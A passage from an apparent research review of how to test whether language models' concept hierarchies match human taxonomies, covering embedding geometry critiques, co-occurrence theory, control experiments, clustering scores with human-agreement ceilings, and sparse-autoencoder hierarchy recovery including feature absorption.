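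The same six tokens show why the nonsense groups looked so orderly in the plots. If v(blegg) is the average of a, b and c, then v(blegg) · g(y) / |v(blegg)|² is exactly 1 for each of those tokens and 0 for d, e and f, as the theory predicts for a real concept. But if we fit the vector to a and b only, the value for c is 0, which shows that the concept is made up. Words gathering at the corners of a polytope are therefore not evidence of a real hierarchy if the corners were fitted to those same words. Park and colleagues used complete word lists for their plots of the animal categories.

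They also used complete word lists for their interventions, which weakens the intervention result more than the previous section suggested. In the toy vocabulary, adding the direction from "rube" to "blegg", scaled to length 1, raises the log-odds of a over d by 0.82 and leaves the odds between a and b unchanged. Meaningless categories therefore produce the same pattern they found when they moved from "plant" to "animal". The intervention would be better evidence if they had measured its effect on held-out words.

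### What Park's reply answers

On emotions, Park pointed out that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy and had only plotted joy words in a plane built from two other vectors. When Park estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' own lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, although a caption in the post had claimed they were at a right angle.

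The theory predicts a positive cosine between joy and sadness, because they are siblings and both contain the vector for "emotion". It does not predict a right angle, because sadness is not the parent of joy. The cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the typical chance value. A positive cosine is also a reasonable description of language, since a text about feelings makes both "bliss" and "anguish" more likely compared with "carburettor". Any opposition between joy and sadness should appear after subtracting the emotion vector from each, but Park's reply does not give that figure. The 0.68 is not a sign of structure, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

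This also reduces the worry about steering. Adding the difference between the joy and sadness vectors should shift the balance between joy words and sadness words, even though adding the joy vector alone would not make sadness words less likely.

Park accepted that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and added controls with random parents and shuffled vectors to the revised version. With random parents, the cosine was far from 0, which Park takes as evidence that high dimension doesn't explain the right angles. This control does rule out that any two concepts would give a right angle. But a random parent usually shares few words with the child, and we have just seen that unrelated vectors give a cosine of about −0.71. The control would have given the same result if the model had learned nothing, so it cannot show whether the right angles come from meaning or from the words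 that parent and child share.

The test that can separate them is the one with a separate 70% sample for each concept (the split-data test), where the shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2 but the real ones stayed near 0. The arithmetic of the toy vocabulary accounts for the −0.2. If the words are perpendicular, the parent has N words, the child has n of them and each sample takes a share p, the expected cosine is roughly

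−(1 − p) / √(N/n + 1 − 2p).

With p = 0.7, this gives −0.24 for a parent twice the size of the child and −0.19 for one three times the size. The results for the shuffled vectors are therefore about what we would expect from meaningless words with partly overlapping lists. Only what the trained vectors of related words have in common can explain why the real vectors gave a different result.

Comparing siblings supports this. In the real unembedding vectors, concepts that are close together in WordNet have similar vectors, including siblings. After shuffling, parents and children remain similar but siblings do not. Likewise, in the toy vocabulary, "lant" has a cosine of 0.58 with its parent "blegg" but 0 with its sibling "nant". Shared membership therefore cannot produce the similarity between siblings.

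### What the reply leaves standing

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reached its final form in April 2025, after the new baselines appeared, and still calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is fair for the polytopes and for the plots in the first version of the paper it criticizes, but too strong for the split-data test, which an untrained model should fail for the same reason the shuffled vectors do.

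But passing the split-data test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose each concept vector is the plain average of its word vectors, and the children divide the parent's words among themselves. The parent's vector is then an average of its children's vectors, weighted by the number of words in each child. With the same weights, the dot products between the parent and the steps to its children average to exactly 0, whatever the word vectors are. Splitting the data moves this average away from 0 when the words have nothing in common, because chance variation then dominates the concept vectors. When the words under a concept share a strong common component, chance variation is negligible and the dot products again average to about 0.

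The test therefore shows mainly that the trained vectors of words under the same concept cluster together, while those of words in the nonsense groups do not. This is a much weaker claim than that the model's concepts are arranged so that one level of a hierarchy can change without disturbing the others. Supporting the stronger claim would require cosines near 0 for individual children, not only on average, measured on words not used in the fit. The clusters could also have other causes, the simplest being that related words appear in the same texts.

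### A hierarchy from counting words

Nava and Wyart work out how much of the geometry such counts can explain. They measure how often two words i and j occur near each other with

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. M is 0 if the words meet as often as chance would have it, positive if they meet more often, and never above 2. Nava and Wyart computed it from English Wikipedia, using a window of 16 words.

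On average, M falls with the distance between the words in WordNet, counted in links. The fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d),

so each further link leaves about 29% of the previous value. The decline also appears among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same depth, which means that depth alone doesn't explain it.

Word2vec in effect learns vectors whose dot products reproduce the table of M values. The main axes along which the words spread out are the eigenvectors of that table. An eigenvector gives each word a weight, and multiplying these weights by the table scales them all by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue measures how far the words spread out along that axis, so the axes with the largest eigenvalues correspond to the most prominent distinctions in the vectors.

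A tree of seven words shows how the hierarchy enters. At the top is "organism", with "plant" and "animal" below it. Below "plant" are "flower" and "tree", and below "animal" are "bird" and "fish". The curve gives these values:

| Links between two words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(d) | 1.967 | 0.572 | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.014 |

We can represent the fine distinction between birds and fish by giving "bird" a weight of +1, "fish" −1 and every other word 0. Each of the other words is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the contributions of "bird" and "fish" cancel and multiplying by the table gives 0 for those words. The multiplication gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". It therefore scales every weight by 1.80, which is the eigenvalue. The distinction between flowers and trees has the same eigenvalue.

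For the coarse distinction between plants and animals, give "plant" a weight x and "flower" and "tree" a weight y. Their counterparts on the animal side get −x and −y, and "organism" gets 0. Multiplying by the table changes the two weights as follows:

- "plant": (f(0) − f(2)) x + 2(f(1) − f(3)) y = 1.801x + 1.047y
- "flower": (f(1) − f(3)) x + (f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)) y = 0.524x + 2.105y

For an eigenvector, the first line must equal λx and the second λy. This gives λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0, whose larger root, 2.71, is the eigenvalue of the plant-animal axis, with y = 0.87x. The finer splits have an eigenvalue of 1.80. The plant-animal eigenvalue is larger because each side of that axis contains related words that add to it, whereas a finer split such as "bird" against "fish" has only one word on each side.

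The seven eigenvalues, calculated without a language model, are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. All seven words have the same sign on the first axis, so it doesn't separate any branches. The next three axes separate the branches from coarse to fine. Nava and Wyart's proof covers regular trees of any depth, provided that f is positive and falls with distance.

### Testing the prediction on word2vec and Gemma

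To see whether real vectors behave this way, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words each from below 21 WordNet concepts. They compared the leading axes that the theory predicts with those of the actual vectors. Because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, and noise can mix their axes, they compared groups of axes rather than single ones.

Word2vec's vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both matched the prediction clearly better than two shuffled baselines. The first baseline shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. The second, stricter baseline kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions, so beating it means that the arrangement of words within the tree matters, not just the selection of words. Gemma's vectors also matched without whitening, so whitening cannot have created this broad pattern. Park and colleagues' right angles, by contrast,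 disappear without whitening.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the match was much weaker but still above the baselines. Nava and Wyart tested only one middle layer in each model and used a single word such as "Cat" as the prompt, so another layer or a full sentence might give a stronger match. So far, the evidence is strongest for the last layer, where the vectors are closest to plain word statistics.

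They then applied Park and colleagues' estimator, again with independent 70% samples, to artificial vectors they had built from only the curve f(d) and the WordNet distances. The cosines clustered near 0 for true parents, as they had for Gemma, and were well away from 0 for random parents. The artificial vectors even separated held-out members of a concept from other words, though with more scatter than Gemma's.

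The artificial vectors in this experiment were built using WordNet distances, so recovering WordNet's hierarchy from them is unsurprising. The experiment shows that co-occurrence that declines with distance is enough to produce the pattern, but it does not show that Gemma acquired the pattern this way. The theory also covers methods like word2vec, not the training of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models).

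Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence the word is in. It also has no layers, so it has no reasoning process to oversee. If word2vec passes a check as easily as a language model does, the check provides little evidence about how the language model reasons.

Agreement with WordNet therefore gives an overseer little evidence that a model shares their ontology, since it is expected by default even from a model that relies on quite different concepts when it answers a question about animals. Disagreement could be more informative. If word2vec places "dolphin" among the mammals and a language model trained on similar text places it among the fish, word counts are a less likely explanation, and the case deserves a closer look.

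### Controls for a sound check

The controls below are in the order it makes sense to run them. The early ones need few resources, and a hierarchy that fails them isn't worth testing further.

1. Hold out words. Fit each concept vector to some of its words and measure everything on the rest, including plots and interventions. A nonsense category should already fail here.
2. Separate parent from child. Estimate the parent from words that play no part in the estimate for the child. Independent 70% samples only do this partially, because a word in the child's sample still has a 70% chance of being in the parent's. Disjoint samples avoid the problem, but they need longer word lists.
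3. Shuffle the vectors among the words and repeat the whole procedure, with the same lists and the same samples. It is best to compare the results link by link, since the average can be close to 0 for purely arithmetical reasons. A second shuffle within each branch shows whether the finer levels are real or only the broad division.
4. Try wrong parents that are nearly right. A random parent such as "furniture" is too easy to reject. For "dog", the overseer should try "bird", which is also a kind of animal and has a word list of similar character.
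5. Run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. For whitened unembedding vectors this should add little to the shuffle. It matters more for activations, because names that share a word piece, such as "sugar maple" and "red maple", can have similar activations before any training.
6. Repeat the measurement without whitening. The right angles will probably go, but similarity between siblings and the order of the splits from coarse to fine should remain if they are more than a product of the rescaling.
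7. Compare the model with word2vec vectors built from similar text, using the same words and the same scoring. Whatever word2vec achieves is the amount of hierarchy that word counts supply for free, and only the model's departures from it, in either direction, can be evidence of anything further.

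## Scoring the match with human categories

An overseer can compare a hierarchy that survives these controls with a human one. To do so, the overseer must choose a reference taxonomy, a score, and a ceiling, which is the highest score it is reasonable to expect. Each choice can change the verdict on the same model.

### Choosing a reference taxonomy

Eight animals are enough to show the difficulty. Most people would sort them into three groups:

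- mammals: dolphin, bat, dog
- birds: robin, penguin
- fish: trout, shark, eel

A biologist who classifies by descent would reject the third group. Trout share a more recent ancestor with dolphins than with sharks, so any branch of the family tree that contains the trout and the shark also contains the dolphin. WordNet keeps "fish" as a category under "aquatic vertebrate" but puts the dolphin among the mammals. Everyday categories can be even looser. *From Tokens to Thoughts* uses psychology data sets, including one Eleanor Rosch published in 1973 that lists the bat as an atypical bird. A model that grouped the bat with the robin would match Rosch's data but not WordNet.

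The right reference depends on the overseer's question. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that the US Supreme Court counted the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow ordinary usage over botany. An overseer would want the court's classification when auditing a model that classifies imports, but the botanical one when auditing a plant-breeding assistant.

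Some human category systems are not trees of "is a kind of" links. *THINGSplus*, a set of ratings for pictures of objects, uses 53 everyday categories such as "breakfast food", "container" and "farm animal". These categories overlap, since a cow is both an animal and a farm animal, but a tree gives each concept only one parent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) arranges 33,732 concepts by the Library of Congress Classification, which libraries use to shelve books by subject. In that classification, a concept's parent is the field it belongs to, as mathematics belongs to science. A model could order its concepts perfectly from general to specific and still score badly against such a scheme.

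### What the scores measure

Parent accuracy is the share of concepts that sit under the correct parent. Sakata and colleagues used it to score their placements. If a model puts the dolphin under fish but places the other seven animals correctly, its parent accuracy is 7/8, or 0.88. The score is easy to read, but it only works if both hierarchies use the same names for the parents. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TaxoBench* that models invent their own labels when they write taxonomies, so there are no shared names to match.

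The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids names by looking at pairs of items. Let N be the number of pairs, A the number that the reference puts together, B the number that the model puts together, and T the number that both put together. Then

ARI = (T − AB/N) / (½(A + B) − AB/N),

where AB/N is the overlap to expect if the items were dealt at random into groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score 0 on average.

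Eight animals make 28 pairs. The reference grouping puts 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of them together. With the dolphin among the fish, the model's groups have two, two and four members, which puts 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 pairs together. The two groupings share five of these pairs. The expected overlap is 7 × 8 / 28 = 2, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (5 − 2) / (7.5 − 2) = 0.55, where 7.5 is the mean of 7 and 8.

Suppose instead that the model keeps the dolphin with the mammals and moves the shark there too. The group sizes are again two, two and four, five pairs agree, and the ARI is still 0.55. But an overseer should read the two errors very differently, because putting the dolphin with the fish suggests that the model sorts by habitat, while putting the shark with the dogs and bats suggests no rule and may just be noise.

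A model that sorted all eight animals by habitat would put five in the water (dolphin, penguin, trout, shark, eel), two in the air (bat, robin) and the dog alone on land. Its ARI would be 0.04, close to chance, even though its rule is consistent. Counting the penguin as a land animal raises the ARI to 0.18, so one debatable case has a large effect. The biologist's grouping, which puts the shark in a separate class from the trout and eel, scores 0.79.

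Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes a similar comparison with a different currency. It asks how much learning an item's group in one system reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. If I is this mutual information, E[I] is its expected value under random assignment, and H₁ and H₂ are the uncertainties of the two groupings, then

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E[I]).

For the eight animals, the scores are:

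| The model's grouping | Parent accuracy | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin moved to fish | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Shark moved to mammals | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Sorted by descent, shark on its own | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Sorted by water, air and land | 0.63 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

(The parent accuracy in the last row treats water as fish, air as birds and land as mammals.)

Unlike the scores in the table, a score against a second reference taxonomy, which groups animals by habitat, distinguishes moving the dolphin from moving the shark. The ordinary classes score 0.04 against the habitat grouping. Moving the dolphin raises that to 0.45, while moving the shark lowers it to −0.18. One animal is weak evidence for a habitat rule, as it was when Llama 3.1 8B seemed to place the dolphin's group among the fish, but the same comparison could be quite informative with hundreds of concepts. The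 overseer would have to guess the rival rule in advance.

ARI and AMI also ignore the levels of a hierarchy. Suppose the reference groups mammals and birds under "warm-blooded animal". Moving the robin to the mammals is then a smaller error than moving it to the fish, but the ARI is 0.65 either way. A correlation of tree distances can distinguish these errors. We count the links between each pair of animals in each tree, then correlate the two lists of 28 distances. Moving the robin to the mammals scores 0.84, and moving it to the fish scores 0.59. The dolphin and shark errors still score almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.47. The score also depends on arbitrary choices in the reference, because each extra level in a taxonomy, such as WordNet's "chordate", increases the distance between the animals on either side of it.

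All of these scores fall when the model simply draws finer distinctions than the reference. Zhang and colleagues had models organise the papers cited in published surveys of language-model research, then compared the results with the surveys' own taxonomies. On 15 surveys, GPT-5's ARI rose from 0.13 to 0.21 when they told it how many categories the expert had used.

The last score, correlation with typicality ratings, measures whether some quantity in the model ranks the members of a category in the same order as people do. It doesn't measure whether the model and people agree on which things belong to the category. A model could correctly rank robin above penguin and still count the bat as a bird.

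### How well people agree with each other

The fair ceiling for a model's score is the agreement between people, measured with the same score on the same items. Two people sorting those items would not reach the maximum of 1, and if overseers differ among themselves, a model cannot match all of them. A score of 0.55 may therefore be better than it looks.

Marti and colleagues measured how far people share even common concepts. They recruited 1,799 people, half for animals and half for politicians, and gave each person one target, such as "finch". Participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, each pair twice, and chose which member of the pair was more similar to the target. They repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so most of them had a stable view. The reported agreement between two people averaged only 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures are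 hard to interpret, because the average rate of matching answers on a choice between two options cannot fall much below 50% however people divide. The 33% must therefore come from some stricter calculation.

Their clustering analysis is more useful here. It allows for inconsistent answers and penalises unnecessary groups, yet it still found between 5 and 13 distinct versions of each animal concept among about a hundred people. Participants also expected more agreement than there was. A team of overseers might therefore write a taxonomy together without noticing that they mean different things by its terms.

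Zhang and colleagues measured a ceiling directly by having two annotators, who did not see the published taxonomies, independently organise the papers from ten of the surveys. The ARI between the two annotators was 0.23. Against the published taxonomies, one scored 0.70 and the other 0.23. Current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, averaged 0.36 on the same ten surveys, above the agreement between the two people. By this score the models have no clear room to improve, but the ceiling is shaky because it rests on a single pair of annotators.

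The result reverses when the score uses the hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues also compared the chain of categories above each paper, from the top of the tree down. The two people scored 0.51 against each other, while the models scored 0.28 against the experts, hardly better than the 0.27 for a tree with no organisation. The models' trees had between three and four levels on average, and the experts' had almost five. This score also has a weakness, because a control that scrambled the placement of the papers still reached 0.49. An overseer therefore needs a separate floor and ceiling for each score.

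The models also agreed with one another (ARI of 0.46) more than the people did. Using a second model to check the first one's categories could therefore give false reassurance, since both may differ from human categories in the same way.

The ceiling on a model's score is different when the human reference is an average. In *THINGSplus*, the average typicality ratings have a reliability of 0.97 across the 53 categories. A model compared with those averages could in principle score that high, but an individual person would usually score lower, because individual quirks cancel out in the average.

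### Categories in the vectors of forty models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* is the largest comparison of this kind on internal representations. It covers 1,049 items in 34 categories, drawn from three classic experiments of the 1970s, and tests models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each item, the experimenters took the static embedding (the fixed vector that the model looks up for a word before any processing) and the activations from every layer for a short sentence of the form "This is a robin". They grouped each set of vectors with k-means, which places a given number of centres so that items lie as close as possible to their nearest one.

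The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Choosing the best layer by its AMI on the same items slightly inflates the second figure. Model size made no clear difference in English, but larger models did better in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, probably because small ones were trained on too little text in those languages. The categories also appear early in training. In OLMo-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

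The static figure of 0.45 needs some caution because it doesn't match a table in the paper's appendix, which gives static scores for each model and data set. None of those scores exceeds 0.29, so no average of them comes near 0.45. BERT-large has 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16. The table's columns may also be in the wrong order, since it lists negative values for a version of the score that cannot be negative.

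Word2vec and GloVe, a similar method, reach an AMI close to that of the best layers of modern models. So, as with the geometry, an AMI of 0.55 in a new model would be little evidence of how it reasons. It is also unclear how far 0.55 is below the ceiling, because the comparison doesn't include the AMI between two people's groupings of the same items.

The paper's more striking claim is that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. It scores a set of groups C for items X by

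L = I(X; C) + β D,

where the first term is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. With β set to 1, the groups that k-means found had a lower L than the human categories in every model. The paper reads this as a sign that models favour statistical efficiency and people favour richness of meaning. But k-means chooses its groups precisely to make D small in the model's own space, and the human categories had no such advantage. We would expect k-means to win even if the model's concepts were very similar to ours.

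### Typicality, and whether distance measures it

For typicality, the experimenters correlated human ratings with the cosine similarity between an item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". Most models scored below 0.2. BERT-large's static embeddings scored 0.25 to 0.38 across the three data sets, but its best layer for grouping scored −0.12 to 0.15. Word2vec scored 0.35 to 0.44, above nearly all the modern models. The text half of CLIP, a system trained to match captions with images, scored 0.28 to 0.53.

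The result table captions describe the measurement differently from the main text, as the cosine between an item and the centre of its group. They also state that a higher human score means a less typical item, in which case a positive correlation would mean that the model disagrees with people. The main text probably describes what the experimenters did, but the conflict matters to anyone who wants to repeat the test.

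Distance in an embedding is also a doubtful measure of typicality. The idea comes from a psychological theory that treats a concept as a region of a space, with typical members near the middle. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that members of a broad category like "furniture" share few concrete attributes, so a single central point summarises them badly. Narrower categories such as "chair" are more coherent.

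In Park and colleagues' theory, every bird word has the same dot product with the vector for "bird", so a model with an ideal hierarchy would have no typicality gradient along that direction. A model with a good hierarchy could therefore have a low typicality correlation.

The match can also depend on context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) changed the sentence around each word, for instance by asking about its category or a typical situation involving it. Across 23 models, each concept moved in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. If "robin" and "penguin" move differently, their distances from "bird" may change from one sentence to the next.

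Activations can encode human-like gradations that raw distance doesn't reveal. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built each direction from ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", and measured how far 360 words lay along it. In two Llama models, these positions correlated with human ratings on 32 scales, at between 0.3 and more than 0.8. They did not test typicality, but a direction fitted to typical and atypical members of some categories and tested on others would be a fairer test than the cosine similarity between a member and its category's name.

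### Asking for examples in Italian

Another way to study typicality is to see which examples come to mind first. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 ordinary things, such as dogs and hammers. These are basic-level categories, the middle level of generality at which people usually name objects. They gave eight open models the same task and ranked the examples by how readily people or models produced them.

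Even the best model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, shared only about a quarter of its top five examples with people. It did well on dogs, matching three of the five breeds that came most readily to Italians (German shepherd, golden retriever and labrador), but it gave the beagle and the Siberian husky where they gave the dachshund and the chihuahua. Pedrotti and colleagues counted only exact matches of wording and did not report the overlap between two groups of people, so there is again no human level of agreement to compare with the model's. The human ranking also depends somewhat on the method used. When the researchers ranked the same answers by how many people gave them, the top five came out in the same order for only 14% of the categories.

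A second test is closer to checking a hierarchy. Pedrotti and colleagues gave the models up to ten examples produced by people, followed by "are types of" and a category name, and recorded which name made the sentence most probable. The models were right 84% to 98% of the time when choosing among 187 basic categories, but only 38% to 64% of the time when choosing among 12 broader ones, such as "plant" and "vehicle". Part of the gap comes from wording. The Italian for "Christmas tree" contains the word for "fir", so the narrow category is easy to guess, and few people would write that a Christmas tree is a type of plant. Even so, an overseer should not assume that a model that matches examples to basic categories well is equally reliable with broader ones.

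In the typicality test, the models had to pick which of two examples people produce more readily, so guessing would score 50%. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 73% for categories where people had offered few examples and 61% where they had offered many. It also did better when the two examples differed more in how readily people produced them. This is modest evidence of a typicality gradient. The test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, so it requires no assumption about distance.

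### Comparisons with newer models

The strongest models' weights are private, so comparisons that include these models rely on their written output. These comparisons tend to show closer agreement with people than the embedding studies did. In an early example, *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT directly for typicality ratings. According to Pedrotti and colleagues, these correlated with human averages at 0.60 to 0.64. Heyman and Heyman also sensibly set the ceiling by treating the model as one more participant and checking whether its ratings fit the group average as well as an individual person's do.

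*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a related test in which frontier models rated 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions of meaning. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. But when the models described abstract concepts freely, without a list of dimensions, their use of those dimensions was much less like people's.

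*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. Oak made up 95% of the replies for trees, while the most common answer for reptiles made up 27%. Models clearly have preferred examples, regardless of what the distances between their embeddings suggest. But the census measures how much models agree with each other, and models that agree may still differ from people.

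These written answers can't replace a measurement of the model's internals. A model can learn to predict human typicality ratings from text, so one that rates a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin may only be acting as a human simulator. The high correlations of the newer models therefore show that they can predict the human ordering, but don't establish that their own concepts follow it.

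## Recovering a hierarchy without human labels

A method that starts from human categories can only measure how well those categories fit the model, so it misses a grouping such as "sea creature" if nobody included it. An overseer looking for ontology mismatch would rather recover the model's groupings first, then compare them with human ones.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, argue for this order for vision models. A hierarchy written in advance may not match the representations a model uses, so they derive the links between concepts from the model's activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already done something similar for text, building "feature families" from how often features occur together.

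### From activations to a graph

The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation h, the SAE computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary,

z = σ(W₁h + b₁),

where σ sets most of the strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as W₂z + b₂, so each column of W₂ is the vector of one feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means from the inputs that activate it.

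Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, turned such dictionaries into hierarchies with Wittenmayer and colleagues' method and some extra pruning:

1. Run the SAE on 500,000 images and record the strength of every feature on each one. Drop features that are active on fewer than 20 images.
2. For each pair of features, compute C(i, j), the share of j's total strength that falls on images where i is also active. If j always has the same strength, this is simply the probability that i is active given that j is.
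3. Where C(i, j) is at least 0.9, draw a link from i, the parent, to j, the child.
4. Remove small trees, in which the top feature has fewer than five descendants. Also remove features with about 300 children or more, which tend to be active everywhere and mean nothing in particular.
5. Remove every link that a longer path makes redundant.

Suppose the feature "tennis" is active on 1,000 images, "racket" on 500 and "serve" on 100, always at the same strength.

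| Given that this feature is active | Tennis | Racket | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | – | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Racket | 0.92 | – | 0.19 |
| Serve | 0.98 | 0.95 | – |

Three of the probabilities reach 0.9, which gives links from tennis to racket, from tennis to serve and from racket to serve. The link from tennis to serve is redundant, because a path through racket already connects them. What remains is a chain with tennis at the top, racket below it and serve at the bottom. (Step 4 would delete so small a tree unless tennis were itself below something larger, such as "sport".)

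A serve is not a kind of racket, though. A link means only that the parent is nearly always present when the child is, which can be true of kinds, of parts and of things that just appear together. Grandien and colleagues accept this looser relation and count a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis. An overseer who compares such a graph with WordNet should therefore expect some disagreement that comes from the looser relation rather than from the model. The links also depend on the threshold. At 0.93, the link from tennis to racket would disappear, and serve would have two unconnected parents.

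Wittenmayer and colleagues warn that measuring co-activation over whole images can produce false links, such as one between "cow" and "field", so they measured it within small patches. In their user study, people rated most of the linked pairs as mostly or fully related. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, agreed with the direction of about 80% of the links between consistent and related concepts, where guessing would give 50%.

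### Why a parent may go silent

The graph depends on the parent being active together with the child, but SAE training works against this. *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren) gives an example of this failure, called absorption: a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because the feature for "short" has taken over its role.

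*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the training loss. The idea fits in a few lines. Let p be the vector for tennis, let q be a vector at right angles to it for whatever is special about a serve, and let c be how strongly the serve is present. The activation is p + cq. An SAE with features p and q rebuilds it using the strengths 1 and c. But the SAE could also replace q with q + δp, for some δ between 0 and 1, and use the strengths 1 − δc and c:

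(1 − δc) p + c (q + δp) = p + cq.

The result is equally accurate, but the total strength has fallen from 1 + c to 1 + c − δc, so training that penalises total strength favours a larger δ. (The reduction is smaller, but still present, if we rescale the new vector to length 1.) At δ = 1 and c = 1, the tennis feature has zero strength on a picture of a serve. This also helps a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the k places for another feature.

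Grandien and colleagues call this silence hard absorption. They also identify soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger. For example, when δ = 0.5 in the equation, the strength of tennis falls from 1 to 0.5 as c rises from 0 to 1.

Hard absorption can look like ontology mismatch. If the tennis feature failed to fire on 80% of serves, C(tennis, serve) would be 0.2 and the link would disappear. An overseer might conclude that the model does not connect serves with tennis, even though its activations contain the tennis vector on every serve.

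An SAE can also lose the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this case, in which fruit, apple, banana and pear collapse into a single direction. Suppose that k children are present, that each active feature costs a penalty λ, and that ignoring what is special about a child adds an error of α². Using only the parent costs λ + kα², while using only the children costs kλ. The parent is cheaper when

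λ > α² k/(k − 1),

which is the boundary that the paper derives. In synthetic data, it predicted the change from one solution to the other to within 15% in all 30 settings. Whether "apple" has its own feature can therefore depend on a penalty that the researcher chose.

### What a good hierarchy should satisfy

Earlier papers on hierarchical SAEs relied heavily on attractive examples, and each used its own measurements. Grandien and colleagues instead list seven requirements and a way to measure each one without human labels:

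| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are to each other |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar a parent's children are, judged by their strongest images |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
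| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child, on images where a child is active |

For tennis and racket, abstractness requires the racket images to resemble each other more than the tennis images do. Hard absorption lowers activation implication, and soft absorption lowers dominance and correlation. Dominance and correlation need to hold only on average, because a model can reasonably assign more confidence to "racket" than to "tennis" when the sport could be squash.

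A high activation implication score is almost guaranteed, because the graph keeps only links with a C of at least 0.9. The abstractness measure passed a sensible check on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images with a known class hierarchy, where about 94% of the links pointed the right way. Sibling similarity is based on image embeddings rather than human judgments, so it will be high if the model treats two unlike things as alike. It helps describe how the model divides the world, but it does not show that a person would find the group meaningful.

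### Six kinds of SAE on images

Grandien and colleagues compared a standard TopK SAE with five designs that encourage or impose a hierarchy:

- A Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The first 96 features have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144. This pushes the early features towards general concepts.
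- A Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity. It has to rebuild the activation from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on.
- Li and Ren's SAE, which divides the features into groups and penalises activity more heavily in some groups than in others.
- A matching-pursuit SAE, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.
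- An SAE with an imposed hierarchy, from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. It has 361 parents with 16 children each, and a child can be active only if its parent is. The design follows Park and colleagues' theory that a child's vector is its parent's plus a further step.

They trained each SAE three times on each of three image encoders. CLIP learned from images with captions and DINOv2 from images alone. The third was Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. On CLIP, the average results were:

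| SAE | Features in the graph | Parents | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Li and Ren's groups | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Imposed hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |

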